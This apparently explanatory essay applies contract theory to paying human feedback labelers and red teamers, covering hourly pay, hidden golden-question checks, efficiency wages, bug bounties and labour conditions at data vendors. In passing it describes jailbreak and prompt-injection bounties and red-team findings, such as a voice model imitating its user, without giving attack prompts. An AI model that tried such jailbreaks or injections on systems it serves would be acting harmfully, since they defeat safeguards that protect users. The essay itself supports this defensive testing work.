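# How to pay human feedback labelers and red teamers

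## Who is paid, for what, and why the pay is hard to design

AI labs, the companies that build large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, pay people for two kinds of work. Labelers judge, rank, correct or write model outputs, which the lab uses to train or test a model. Red teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave so the lab can fix the fault. Labs pay by the hour or by the fault found, or offer bonuses or prizes. Economists study such choices in contract theory, because the form of pay changes what the buyer gets, sometimes in ways the buyer can't see.

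A labeler might read a user's request for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, compare two letters that a chatbot wrote in reply, and click on the better one. That click is a preference label. Red teaming has no such standard task. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), invited researchers looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions despite its safeguards. The first to succeed would win $25,000. A researcher could search for weeks and have nothing to submit.

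### How a lab uses preference labels

One preference label does very little. A lab collects a large number of them and fits a reward model, which is a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y), its estimate of how much people would like the answer. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

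exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

Two answers with equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training moves the scores until these predictions fit the labels as well as they can. The lab then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces answers with high scores. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Another common method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the labeled pairs directly.)

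Labels matter a great deal in bulk, but any one person's labels hardly matter, and this is the first difficulty in designing pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a labeler by a single number η, the share of comparisons that the person judges carefully. On the rest, the person in effect flips a coin. Suppose a hundred labelers contribute equally to a pool and one of them flips a coin every time. About half of those flips will match what careful work would have given, so only about 0.5% of the pool's labels will differ from it because of that person. Many preference datasets already have noise rates above 20%.

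The lab also mixes the pool with data from other sources, some of it AI-generated, and scores the finished model on dozens of measures. Liu and colleagues conclude that a lab can almost never judge one labeler from how the model turns out. The model gets much worse if every labeler answers at random, but a single labeler doing so has no detectable effect on it.

### Who pays whom

Much of the money passes through data companies, which recruit the workers and sell the results to labs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that supply firms like OpenAI and Meta. Scale AI is another large one. For labs buying preference data, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical delivery time of six weeks and a price of about $500,000 for a smaller contract.

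Mercor has the best-documented numbers. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each a day. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a financial document that The Information obtained. According to that document, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and passes roughly two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, which is close to The Star's figure.

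Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. With 30,000 people at work, that figure suggests that nearly everyone in the network is not working for Mercor on a given day, and that the company can replace a contractor quickly.

Pay varies enormously. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of public listings, put the median advertised rate for red-teaming roles open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. Mercor's median was $50, and its rival AfterQuery's was $150. For work in law, medicine and finance, the platforms' rates ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Data labelers in Kenya often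 earn a few dollars a day, according to Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026), reported from Nairobi, where the labeling company Sama has worked for both Meta and OpenAI.

The hourly figures are advertised rates, and the number of hours is uncertain. Mercor's contractors have no set hours, and Fortune (2026) found some logging ten a week and others forty or more. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in the trade for a Verge feature, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Almost all the Mercor workers among them described projects on which the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Software timed one television writer to the second, and the company could deduct minutes that the software classed as unproductive. Managers threatened to remove slow workers from the project. The writer began switching off the timer and finishing tasks for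 free to look faster. An hourly wage combined with that threat is already an incentive scheme, because part of the reward is staying on the project.

Many of Dzieza's interviewees now write rubrics (detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain) or grade answers against somebody else's rubric, instead of comparing two answers. Some write "stumpers", requests that a model can't handle. A stumper might reveal that a model that can solve advanced physics problems still tells a passenger to change trains between two lines that never meet. Writing stumpers is close to red teaming, although the contractor earns an hourly rate for it.

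Other red teamers work for themselves. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report safety flaws in its products. It also runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. Platforms such as Gray Swan's Arena hold open competitions in which people attack models for prize money.

### The basic model

Economists call the payer in such a deal the principal and the person who does the work the agent. The person chooses a level of effort e, at a cost c(e) in time, tedium and other work forgone. The lab can't observe e. It observes a signal s, such as the share of spot checks that a labeler passed, and this signal tends to rise with effort but depends on luck as well. The lab announces a payment rule w(s) in advance. The person then picks the effort that maximises expected pay minus cost:

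E[w(s) | e] − c(e).

Moral hazard is the problem that the payer can't see how much care the other person takes. Suppose a batch of comparisons costs a labeler $20 worth of effort to do carefully and $10 to click through, and the labeler could get $15 worth of benefit from spending the time elsewhere. A flat fee of $35 leaves the labeler with $15 after careful work and $25 after clicking through, so a labeler who thinks only of money will click through.

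Suppose the lab now checks each batch, and careful work passes nine times in ten while careless work passes five times in ten. A bonus of B for passing is worth 0.9B on average to a careful labeler and 0.5B to a careless one. Careful work is therefore worth the extra $10 of effort if 0.4B exceeds $10, which means a bonus above $25. The scheme is then incentive compatible, meaning that the labeler does best by working the way the lab wants. The labeler must also want the job, which is called the participation constraint. With a bonus of about $25, base pay plus the expected bonus of $22.50, minus $20 of effort, must be at least $15, so base pay must be about $12.50. The lab still expects to pay about $35, but it now gets careful work.

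This works much less well when the check is inaccurate. If careful batches pass only six times in ten, the bonus has to exceed $100. To keep its expected bill at $35, the lab would then have to set base pay at minus $25, in effect fining workers when a batch fails. Freelancers are unlikely to accept that. If base pay is zero instead, the expected bill is $60.

Pay also has to account for risk aversion, the ordinary preference for a certain $35 over a gamble that averages $35. Even under the good check, a careful labeler fails one time in ten through bad luck and takes home $12.50. Someone saving for a deposit on a flat, as one of Dzieza's interviewees was, will want extra pay for bearing that risk, and the more closely the lab ties pay to a noisy signal, the more it has to add. Liu and colleagues assume risk-averse labelers in their version of the model, where η stands in for effort and each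 further step in quality is at least as hard for the labeler as the one before. They observe that the design problem becomes trivial if labelers are indifferent to risk, which is true as long as the lab can fine labelers as freely as it pays bonuses.

The model includes only money and effort, so it leaves out people who do the job well because they like it. The same interviewee, for example, enjoyed her first project and said it felt like having a real job.

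### What the lab can check afterwards

Everything in the model depends on the quality of s, which differs between labeling and red teaming. When a red teamer reports a flaw, the lab can usually check it by running the attack again, so it doesn't need to trust the reporter or know how many hours the search took. OpenAI's bounty, for example, accepts reports of planted text taking over a user's AI agent only if the behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time.

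But some of the bounty's other categories require "plausible and material harm", which is a matter of judgment, so the lab and the researcher can agree that an attack works and still disagree about what it's worth. An empty report is even harder to value, because a red teamer who found nothing may have searched hard in a robust model or may not have searched at all, and the lab can't tell which by re-running anything.

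With a preference label, there may be nothing to re-run. Two users can disagree without either making a mistake. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one likes a detailed answer and the other finds it too long. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites language research that attributes disagreement among labelers to ambiguous wording and differing values as well as error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and questions whether labelers always have a preference to report. Some labels express a stable view, while others express a weak one formed on the spot or no view at all, and the lab sees the same click in each case.

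In the model of Liu and colleagues, comparing a labeler's choices with an expert's does little to reveal carelessness when people are closely split between two answers. If 60% of people would prefer the first answer, and the labeler and expert both judge carefully and are each as likely as anyone else to prefer it, they agree 52% of the time. A labeler who flips a coin agrees with the expert almost as often, 50% of the time. On a pair where 95% of people would choose the same answer, the careful labeler agrees about 90% of the time and the coin-flipper still 50%, so carelessness shows up quickly. But in three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the choice was unclear for most pairs.

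Some labeling can be checked more objectively. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and whether an answer contains a factual error doesn't depend on who reads it. Rubrics are partly an attempt to make more work checkable, although somebody still has to decide what they include.

### Four failures and five positions

A payment scheme can fail because labelers make too little effort, for example if they pick the longer answer every time without reading either. It can also lead labelers who read both answers to report dishonestly. A labeler may prefer the short answer but mark the long one because they know the reviewer likes detail. The basic model above does not cover this second failure, since effort is its only hidden choice.

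If a lab pays labelers for agreeing with one another, a group can collude by deciding in a private chat that everyone will choose the first answer, then collect the money without looking at the task. A person can work to the score alone and without lying, often with a good deal of effort. For example, a red teamer paid per flaw may submit twenty rewordings of one attack, which raises the measured output but makes the lab hardly any safer. The lab would have learned more from a second, different attack.

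There are five main approaches to pay. The first is to pay people for their time at a decent rate and choose carefully whom to hire and keep. The second is to hide checks, such as questions with known answers, among the ordinary tasks and pay a bonus to those who pass. The third, peer prediction, is to score each labeler's answers by their statistical relation to other labelers' answers, which removes the need for a known answer. The fourth is to hold contests with prizes for the best performers. The fifth is a bug bounty, which pays a fee for each flaw the lab verifies, however long the search took.

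## The case for paying for time and selecting people carefully

The simplest way to pay a labeler or red teamer is an agreed hourly rate, with careful hiring beforehand and more work afterwards for people who do well. Labelers decide what to spend their effort on as well as how hard to work, so a bonus for the part of the job that a lab can measure draws attention away from the part that it can't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that the best bonus can then be zero. The basic model leaves out the choice of what to work on, so flat pay looks like a mistake in it because a labeler on a flat fee clicks through the batch carelessly.

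### One task and a noisy measure

Start with a labeler who has a single task. Let e be effort, in units that are each worth $1 to the lab. The lab measures x = e + ε, where ε is luck, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². It offers a linear contract, meaning base pay plus an amount proportional to measured quality:

w = base + b·x.

The bonus rate b is the share of each measured dollar that goes to the labeler. Effort e costs the labeler k·e²/2, where the curvature k sets how quickly extra effort gets harder. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus with variance b²σ² is as bad for the labeler as a guaranteed loss of r·b²σ²/2, where r measures the labeler's risk aversion.

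One more unit of effort earns the labeler b and costs k·e, so the labeler chooses e = b/k. The lab can use base pay to divide the gains however the two sides agree, so the best b is the one that makes the total gain largest. That total is the value of the work, minus the cost of the effort, minus the cost of the risk:

b/k − b²/(2k) − r·b²σ²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

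b = 1/(1 + r·k·σ²).

If there is no noise, or the labeler doesn't mind risk, b is 1 and the labeler keeps the full value of any extra effort. If k is 0.02, r is 0.01 and luck gives the measured value of a day's work a standard deviation of $50, then r·k·σ² is 0.5 and the labeler should get about 67 cents of each measured dollar. If the checks are worse and the standard deviation is $100, the rate falls to 33 cents. A higher k also lowers the rate, because the labeler's effort then responds less to the bonus while the bonus exposes them to just as much risk.

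The formula never reduces incentive pay all the way to zero, but many real contracts pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom called this mismatch one of the "most puzzling and troubling failures" of incentive models. They explained fixed wages by adding a second task to the model.

### A second task that the lab can't measure

Suppose a labeler divides attention between speed and judgment. Software logs how many comparisons the labeler finishes, but clicks don't show how carefully the labeler read the two answers. The labeler will give six hours of real attention a day for an ordinary wage, and finds both kinds of attention equally tiring. Each hour of attention to speed produces 20 comparisons, and each comparison is worth 50 cents to the lab for every hour of attention to judgment. An even split of three hours each then produces 60 comparisons worth $1.50 each, or $90 in total.

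A labeler on a flat wage has no reason to favour speed or judgment, and can do what the lab asks and split the day evenly between them. If the lab adds a bonus of 10 cents per comparison, an hour of attention to speed earns an extra $2 and an hour of judgment earns nothing extra. A labeler who thinks only of money then puts all six hours into speed, and maybe works a seventh. The lab gets 120 or 140 comparisons, all worthless, while its log shows that output has at least doubled. A bonus of one cent would do the same damage.

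Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this result for a builder renovating someone's home. The finishing date is easy to measure, but the builder's courtesy and attention to detail are not. Flat pay is best even if luck plays no part in the outcome and the builder is indifferent to risk, provided that the job is worthless to the homeowner without some of the unmeasured attention.

Most labelers wouldn't abandon judgment for one cent, and the general version of the model allows for that. Let B₁ be the value of one more unit of effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task. Let g show how far effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they compete completely). If both tasks have the same cost curvature k, the best bonus rate for the measured task becomes

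b = (B₁ − g·B₂) / (1 + r·k·σ²·(1 − g²)).

When g is 0 and B₁ is 1, this is the single-task formula again. With the numbers that gave 67 cents, the rate drops to 36 cents if judgment is as valuable as speed and g is 0.5. With g still at 0.5, the rate is zero if judgment is worth twice as much as speed, and if it is worth more, the lab should in principle charge people for going fast. However, if reading the prompt properly helps a labeler decide sooner, g is negative and a bonus for speed does some good.

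A lab can also redesign the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A data company could pay bonuses to programmers who test whether code runs, and an hourly rate to people who compare drafts of a letter to a landlord.

This case depends on people doing some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that a worker may enjoy the job up to some limit and needs an incentive only to go beyond it. Without the six willing hours, the labeler on a flat wage would do nothing useful. Experiments on pay and effort, including those on whether bonuses crowd out motivation, help test this assumption.

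The same theory gives a reason for caution about paying remote labelers for their time. Many labelers work from home, and Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that people who do so would get more performance pay, because an employer can't easily keep them from doing other things.

### How labs have chosen labelers

If a lab can't buy careful judgment, it can look for people who already have it. Researchers learned early that this mattered. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they sent their labeling to Scale AI and asked for a very fast turnaround. The labels were informative but lower in quality than the researchers' own. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a team gave its labelers paid training first. After some of the practice comparisons, the labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

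OpenAI used a more detailed selection process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively. After the selection, the researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labelers who replied to a survey, most said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair.

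It's hard to say what the screening achieved. The chosen labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. On the earlier summarisation project, even the researchers agreed only about 73% of the time. Screening didn't raise agreement, but it may still have worked, since OpenAI wanted people who would notice harm to different groups, and people who notice more may well disagree more often. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, also warns that agreement can stay low despite screening.

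*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, selected its labelers more strictly. It used 70 full-time labelers hired through a contractor, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. At one stage the researchers and labelers disagreed strongly about what counts as a harmless answer, for example on gun control, and the researchers concluded that their own criteria were too simple. A bonus for matching the researchers would have rewarded labelers for hiding this disagreement. Because they were on a salary, they could disagree without losing pay.

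A lab that pays for time can still check its labelers' work. The labelers for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) were OpenAI contractors paid by the hour, and OpenAI generally gave about 5% of the tasks to ten labelers each so that it could compare their rankings. A lab can use such comparisons to decide whom to keep or retrain without tying pay to each answer.

Anthropic's early work comes closest to a comparison between pay by the hour and pay by the task. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it sent its most important tasks to a "select" group of about 30 people. Roughly half came from Upwork, where Anthropic paid by the hour, and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week, which is four to six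 times as many per person. Anthropic thought this was partly because they chose to work more and partly because their pay encouraged quicker conversations. The two-task model also predicts that paying by the task makes people work faster. But Anthropic didn't assign people to the two kinds of pay at random, and the number of comparisons doesn't show whether the quicker conversations were worse.

As models have improved, data companies have hired more specialists. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, found that Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier offered $30 to $50 an hour to people who knew biology, Malay or programming in Spanish. Another subsidiary, Remotasks, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates are at least the local minimum wage.

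### Contracted red teamers

A lab can check a reported flaw by running it again, but it can only set a price in advance on flaws it has thought of, which is a reason to pay red teamers for their time. When red teamers tested the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* and say that OpenAI often gives its testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks. Scientists have also assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. A finding that the models did this poorly would be useful, but scientists paid per flaw would earn nothing for it.

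OpenAI chooses testers by subject. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it gave more weight to bias and misinformation. Ahmad and colleagues expect the required expertise to keep rising, because testers have to understand an answer to judge how dangerous it is. Some testers also see early versions of a model without its safeguards, and a successful attack can be useful to criminals. A lab therefore has good reason to check who its testers are.

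This is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale. OpenAI gets more from each paid hour by using the testers' prompts as seeds for automated tests. The paper recommends fair compensation but gives no rates, so job adverts are still the best guide to what red teamers earn.

Anthropic's early red teaming was much less selective. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used 324 American crowdworkers, and the researchers didn't know what any of them were expert in. Most got between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Another 17 people earned $20 an hour. Neither rate depended on whether an attack worked.

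About 50 of these workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. When people on similar terms differ that much, a lab could gain more from finding the right 50 than from adjusting everyone else's pay. However, the figure counts attempts, and a worker paid a fixed price per set could reach a high count with easy ones. Ganguli and colleagues also found that the red teamers enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful, which somewhat supports the assumption that people will work without a bonus.

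### What workers say about hourly pay

Worker organisations argue that much hourly data work comes with too little pay, training and information for anyone to do it well. The most detailed American evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week.

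| What respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They get no pay for training time | 26% |
| They get no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
| They wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| They get paid while no tasks are available | 30% |
| The standards for staying in the job are completely clear | 14% |
| At least once a month they get tasks for which they lack training | 83% |
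| They have been through a suspension | 31% |

Someone who works the median hours at the median wage and spends another eight unpaid hours a week waiting earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (2025), based on more than 50 interviews on four continents, also found that training and meetings at Outlier were mostly unpaid.

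The people interviewed described several ways this could spoil the data. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the poor or unusable work. A biologist said that the company had recruited people with doctorates and then given them the same tasks as everyone else, which wastes the effort of selecting them. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters of its Gemini model to skip answers outside their expertise, and asked them to rate the parts they understood.

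Time limits are worse because they can turn an hourly wage into pay per task. A Telus worker described getting five minutes' pay to review a video that could last three hours. Anyone who watches for longer than that does so unpaid. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and would get nothing if it didn't, so the pay depended on success, whatever the hourly rate. Of the 69% of respondents whose jobs set estimated times, more than half said the times were often too short for accurate work.

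The survey has weaknesses as evidence about quality. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and they didn't compare the labels of different workers. Still, the time limits are a clear example of the speed bonus in the two-task model. They are a reason to doubt jobs that are hourly in name only, but not a reason to avoid paying for the time that careful work takes.

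### Idling and the threat of losing the job

Someone on a true hourly wage can still sit at the screen and do very little. The standard answer is for the lab to pay more than people could get elsewhere and drop those it catches idling. People then have a reason to work, because they want to keep the job, even though no single task carries a bonus. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage.

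Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out how high the wage must be in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. Let c be the weekly cost to a labeler of working carefully, and z the weekly income of someone without the job. Let q be the rate at which the lab catches idlers, s the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, and a the rate at which people out of work find an equally good job. With an interest rate of i, people work carefully if

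w ≥ z + c + (c/q)·(a + s + i).

Suppose that careful work costs the labeler $100 a week, that z is $400, and that the lab takes ten weeks on average to catch an idler, so q is 0.1. If a steady job lasts 100 weeks on average and finding another takes 25 weeks, s is 0.01 and a is 0.04. Ignoring interest, the wage must be at least $550 a week, only $50 more than the sum of z and the cost of careful work.

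If the job is instead a gig that lasts four weeks on average, and a similar one is available after two weeks, the required wage jumps to $1,250. Someone who idles has only about a 29% chance of getting caught before the project ends, and loses very little if caught. If people could replace the job immediately, no wage would be high enough to deter idling.

Labeling has features of both cases. Mercor's network is so large that a contractor who loses a place there may wait a long time for another. But Dawn's report describes a woman in Medellín who works for five labeling platforms at once, so losing one would cost her only part of her income. Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had been with their current employers for a median of one year, though individual projects may have been much shorter.

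The chance of losing the job must also depend on whether the worker idles. Suspending careful people by mistake raises s, and in the example each 0.05 increase in s adds $50 to the weekly wage the company has to pay. Unclear standards make such mistakes more likely. If managers drop people for being slow, the threat works like a bonus for speed. One worker at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs.

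Higher pay also reduces turnover. Turnover is expensive because new labelers need training and get faster with practice, yet many leave over poor pay, according to an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Some companies have responded by recruiting people with few other options, including disabled people. That also makes the threat of dismissal stronger, but it does so by relying on their lack of alternatives.

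The obvious fix for short projects is to keep working with the same people after the project ends. Anthropic's select workers regularly got high-priority tasks, so they had future work to lose. A data company could similarly promise its careful labelers the next project or a raise. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out, however, that when a worker accepts less now for more later, the employer can keep the difference by claiming that the work was bad. A company that cared about its reputation would be less likely to do this, but new recruits often can't find out how a company treated earlier workers, and many data workers sign non-disclosure agreements. One interviewee with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that many colleagues had been promised raises and were then the first to be laid off.

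## The case for bonuses tied to hidden checks

An hourly wage gives a labeler little reason to take care if the project will be over in a month anyway, but a bonus for passing checks gives them one. If the lab mixes its checks in with the ordinary items and labelers can't tell them apart, they have to do well on everything to do well on the checks. The two-task model seems to rule out such bonuses because people focus on what the lab measures, but labelers can only do that if they know which items are checks.

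The lab still needs a check that measures care without punishing honest disagreement.

### Expert review, repeats and golden questions

The traditional check is expert review, in which a manager or senior labeler judges some of the same pairs and the lab counts how often the labeler agrees with the reviewer. Sometimes the lab does want labels that match the reviewer's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes InstructGPT among the projects that use labelers as an extension of the designers' judgment, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". In such a project, a label that differs from the researchers' is a mistake, but the same label may be good data for a lab that wants to learn what users like.

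Expert review also takes a lot of comparisons. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels a reviewer would have to inspect to tell a fully careful labeler from a less careful one. On three of their four datasets, even an ideal reviewer who knew what share of people would prefer each answer would need to inspect between 100 and 500. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean a few hundred checks a week. A lab that has enough expert time for this could have the experts do the labeling instead, but it would still need a way to check their work.

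Their alternative is self-consistency monitoring. The lab shows the labeler some pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match, as survey designers often do. Let θ be the labeler's share of careful comparisons (the η of the first section). The rest are coin flips, and two coin flips match half the time. Two careful labels match unless the labeler has a change of mind, which happens with a small probability δ/2. The chance of a match is then

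1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2.

With δ at 0.02, the value in the paper's main simulations, a fully careful labeler matches their own label 99% of the time, and one who is careful half the time does so about 75% of the time. These rates are the same whether other people would split 95 to 5 or 50 to 50 on the pair, because the lab compares each labeler only with themselves. The lab pays for some duplicate labels but doesn't need an expert.

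The weak point is the assumption that careless labelers choose at random, because they often follow a rule. A labeler who always picks the longer answer will give matching answers every time. Swapping the order of the two answers catches labelers who always click on the left, but not those who go by length.

The check can also fail people who are trying. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people answered the same political question almost at random when interviewers asked it again months later. A careful labeler with no settled view looks the same as one who answers at random. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the lab meant "emotionally supportive" will be consistent but still measure the wrong thing. The paper reports that dropping the least consistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict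 on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It treats this as a sign of how much noise the data contained. But the filter may have removed people who found the prompts difficult, and the consistency scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

A golden question avoids the problem of honest disagreement by using a pair on which nearly everyone would agree. The lab knows the answer in advance and hides the pair among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a follow-up by mostly the same team, build a bonus scheme on such items. If the answer is certain, a labeler gets it right whenever they take care and half the time when they don't, so the chance of a right answer is

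θ + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2.

The chance of passing each of the three checks is (1 + cθ)/2. The value of c is 1 for a golden question and 1 − δ for a repeat, and for expert review it depends on how divided people are. A check's Fisher information, which measures how well it detects small changes in θ, is c²/(1 − c²θ²). The table gives this for a labeler with θ = 0.9 and assumes for expert review that the expert is as divided as everyone else.

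| Check | Chance that a fully careful labeler passes | Checks needed to equal one golden question |
|---|---|---|
| Golden question | 100% | 1 |
| Repeat of the same pair | 99% | 1.2 |
| Expert review, people split 95 to 5 | 90% | 4 |
| Expert review, people split 80 to 20 | 68% | 36 |
| Expert review, people split 60 to 40 | 52% | about 3,300 |

### Where to set the pass mark

If the bonus requires correct answers to two golden questions, someone who flips a coin throughout wins it 25% of the time. If it requires correct answers to ten, they win it 0.1% of the time. But a labeler with θ = 0.9, whom most labs would be glad to have, has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly and would miss the ten-question bonus on about 40% of batches.

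The obvious fix is to allow a mistake or two.

| Rule for the bonus | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right out of 2 | 25% | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 60% | 100% |
| At least 9 out of 10 | 1% | 24% | 91% | 100% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 5% | 53% | 99% | 100% |

The rule of eight out of ten pays almost every good labeler and hardly any coin-flippers, but it gives people very little reason to be better than good. Going from θ = 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of the bonus by 46 percentage points, while going from 0.9 to 1 raises it by one. A labeler who has been taking full care and understands the scheme can ease off with almost no effect on their chance of the bonus. Under the strict rule, going from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance by 40 percentage points, but whether someone who falls slightly short gets the bonus depends largely on luck.

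### How fast each contract approaches the ideal

If the lab could see θ directly, it would choose the level of care it wanted and pay just enough to get it. Basing pay on checks costs more, because the pay then depends partly on luck and a risk-averse labeler wants extra money for taking that risk. Liu and colleagues worked out how fast this extra cost disappears as the number of checks, n, grows.

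With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a binary contract (base pay plus a fixed bonus for passing) and to 1/n under a linear contract, which here rewards the share of checks passed. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under the linear contract, but only to about 44% under the binary one. Provably, no contract of any form can improve on the 1/n rate.

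The rate for bonuses is much slower than is usual for statistical tests because labelers choose θ after they learn how the lab will pay them. More checks make the bonus safer for anyone comfortably above the pass mark, so labelers lower θ towards the mark, where luck again affects whether they pass. If θ were fixed above the mark, the chance of failing would fall exponentially as the lab added checks.

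The golden-questions paper shows this most clearly for a labeler who writes answers instead of comparing them. Suppose that the quality scores of the answers scatter around the labeler's chosen level θ with a standard deviation of 1. The lab scores n answers and pays a bonus W if their average reaches a mark τ. Raising θ slightly then raises the expected bonus at the rate

W · √(n/2π) · exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2).

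This is a bell-shaped curve centred on the pass mark. It gets taller and narrower as n grows, so the bonus gives a strong incentive near the mark and almost none elsewhere. The labeler does best at the point above the mark where the curve falls to the marginal cost of effort. For large n, that point is roughly √(log n / n) above the mark, and the chance of failing there is proportional to 1/√(n log n).

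Suppose a labeler working at the lab's target quality values the effort of further improvement at one bonus per point. With 100 scored answers, the lab has to set the mark for the bonus 0.17 points below the target, and the labeler misses the bonus 4.8% of the time. With 400 scored answers and the same mark, the miss rate would drop to 0.04% if the labeler's behaviour didn't change, but the labeler would have a reason to ease off. To keep quality at the target, the lab has to raise the mark to 0.10 points below it, and the labeler still misses the bonus 2.1% of the time.

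A linear contract pays the same amount for each passed check, so there is no threshold for labelers to drift towards, and extra care always raises their expected pay. Luck still affects the average result over n checks, but its variance falls as 1/n. In the paper's simulations on four preference datasets, the linear contract approached the ideal faster, though the simulations used invented functions for what labelers want and how burdensome they find effort.

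The two rates describe what happens when n is large and leave out the constants, so I would not rely on them much for a small set of checks.

According to the follow-up paper, another advantage of the bonus is that a pass mark gives the lab clearer control over the standard of work than a rate per check does.

### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for a good golden question. Its answer should be highly certain, because otherwise a labeler who gets it wrong may just have an honest difference of opinion. The question should also look like the ordinary items, or labelers will be careful only on the golden questions. Two similar short histories of the bed fail the first criterion, because nobody could say which one a careful labeler should choose.

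The paper's method for finding good golden questions at low cost is to run an existing reward model over the unlabeled pairs and keep those on which it is most confident. Human experts can then remove the bad ones. In most tests across six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded one for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The paper recommends a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, partly because groups of labelers can more easily identify and share a smaller set.

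Researchers tested the idea on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs from a safety dataset. In one golden question, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media. One answer explained how, and the other advised against it.

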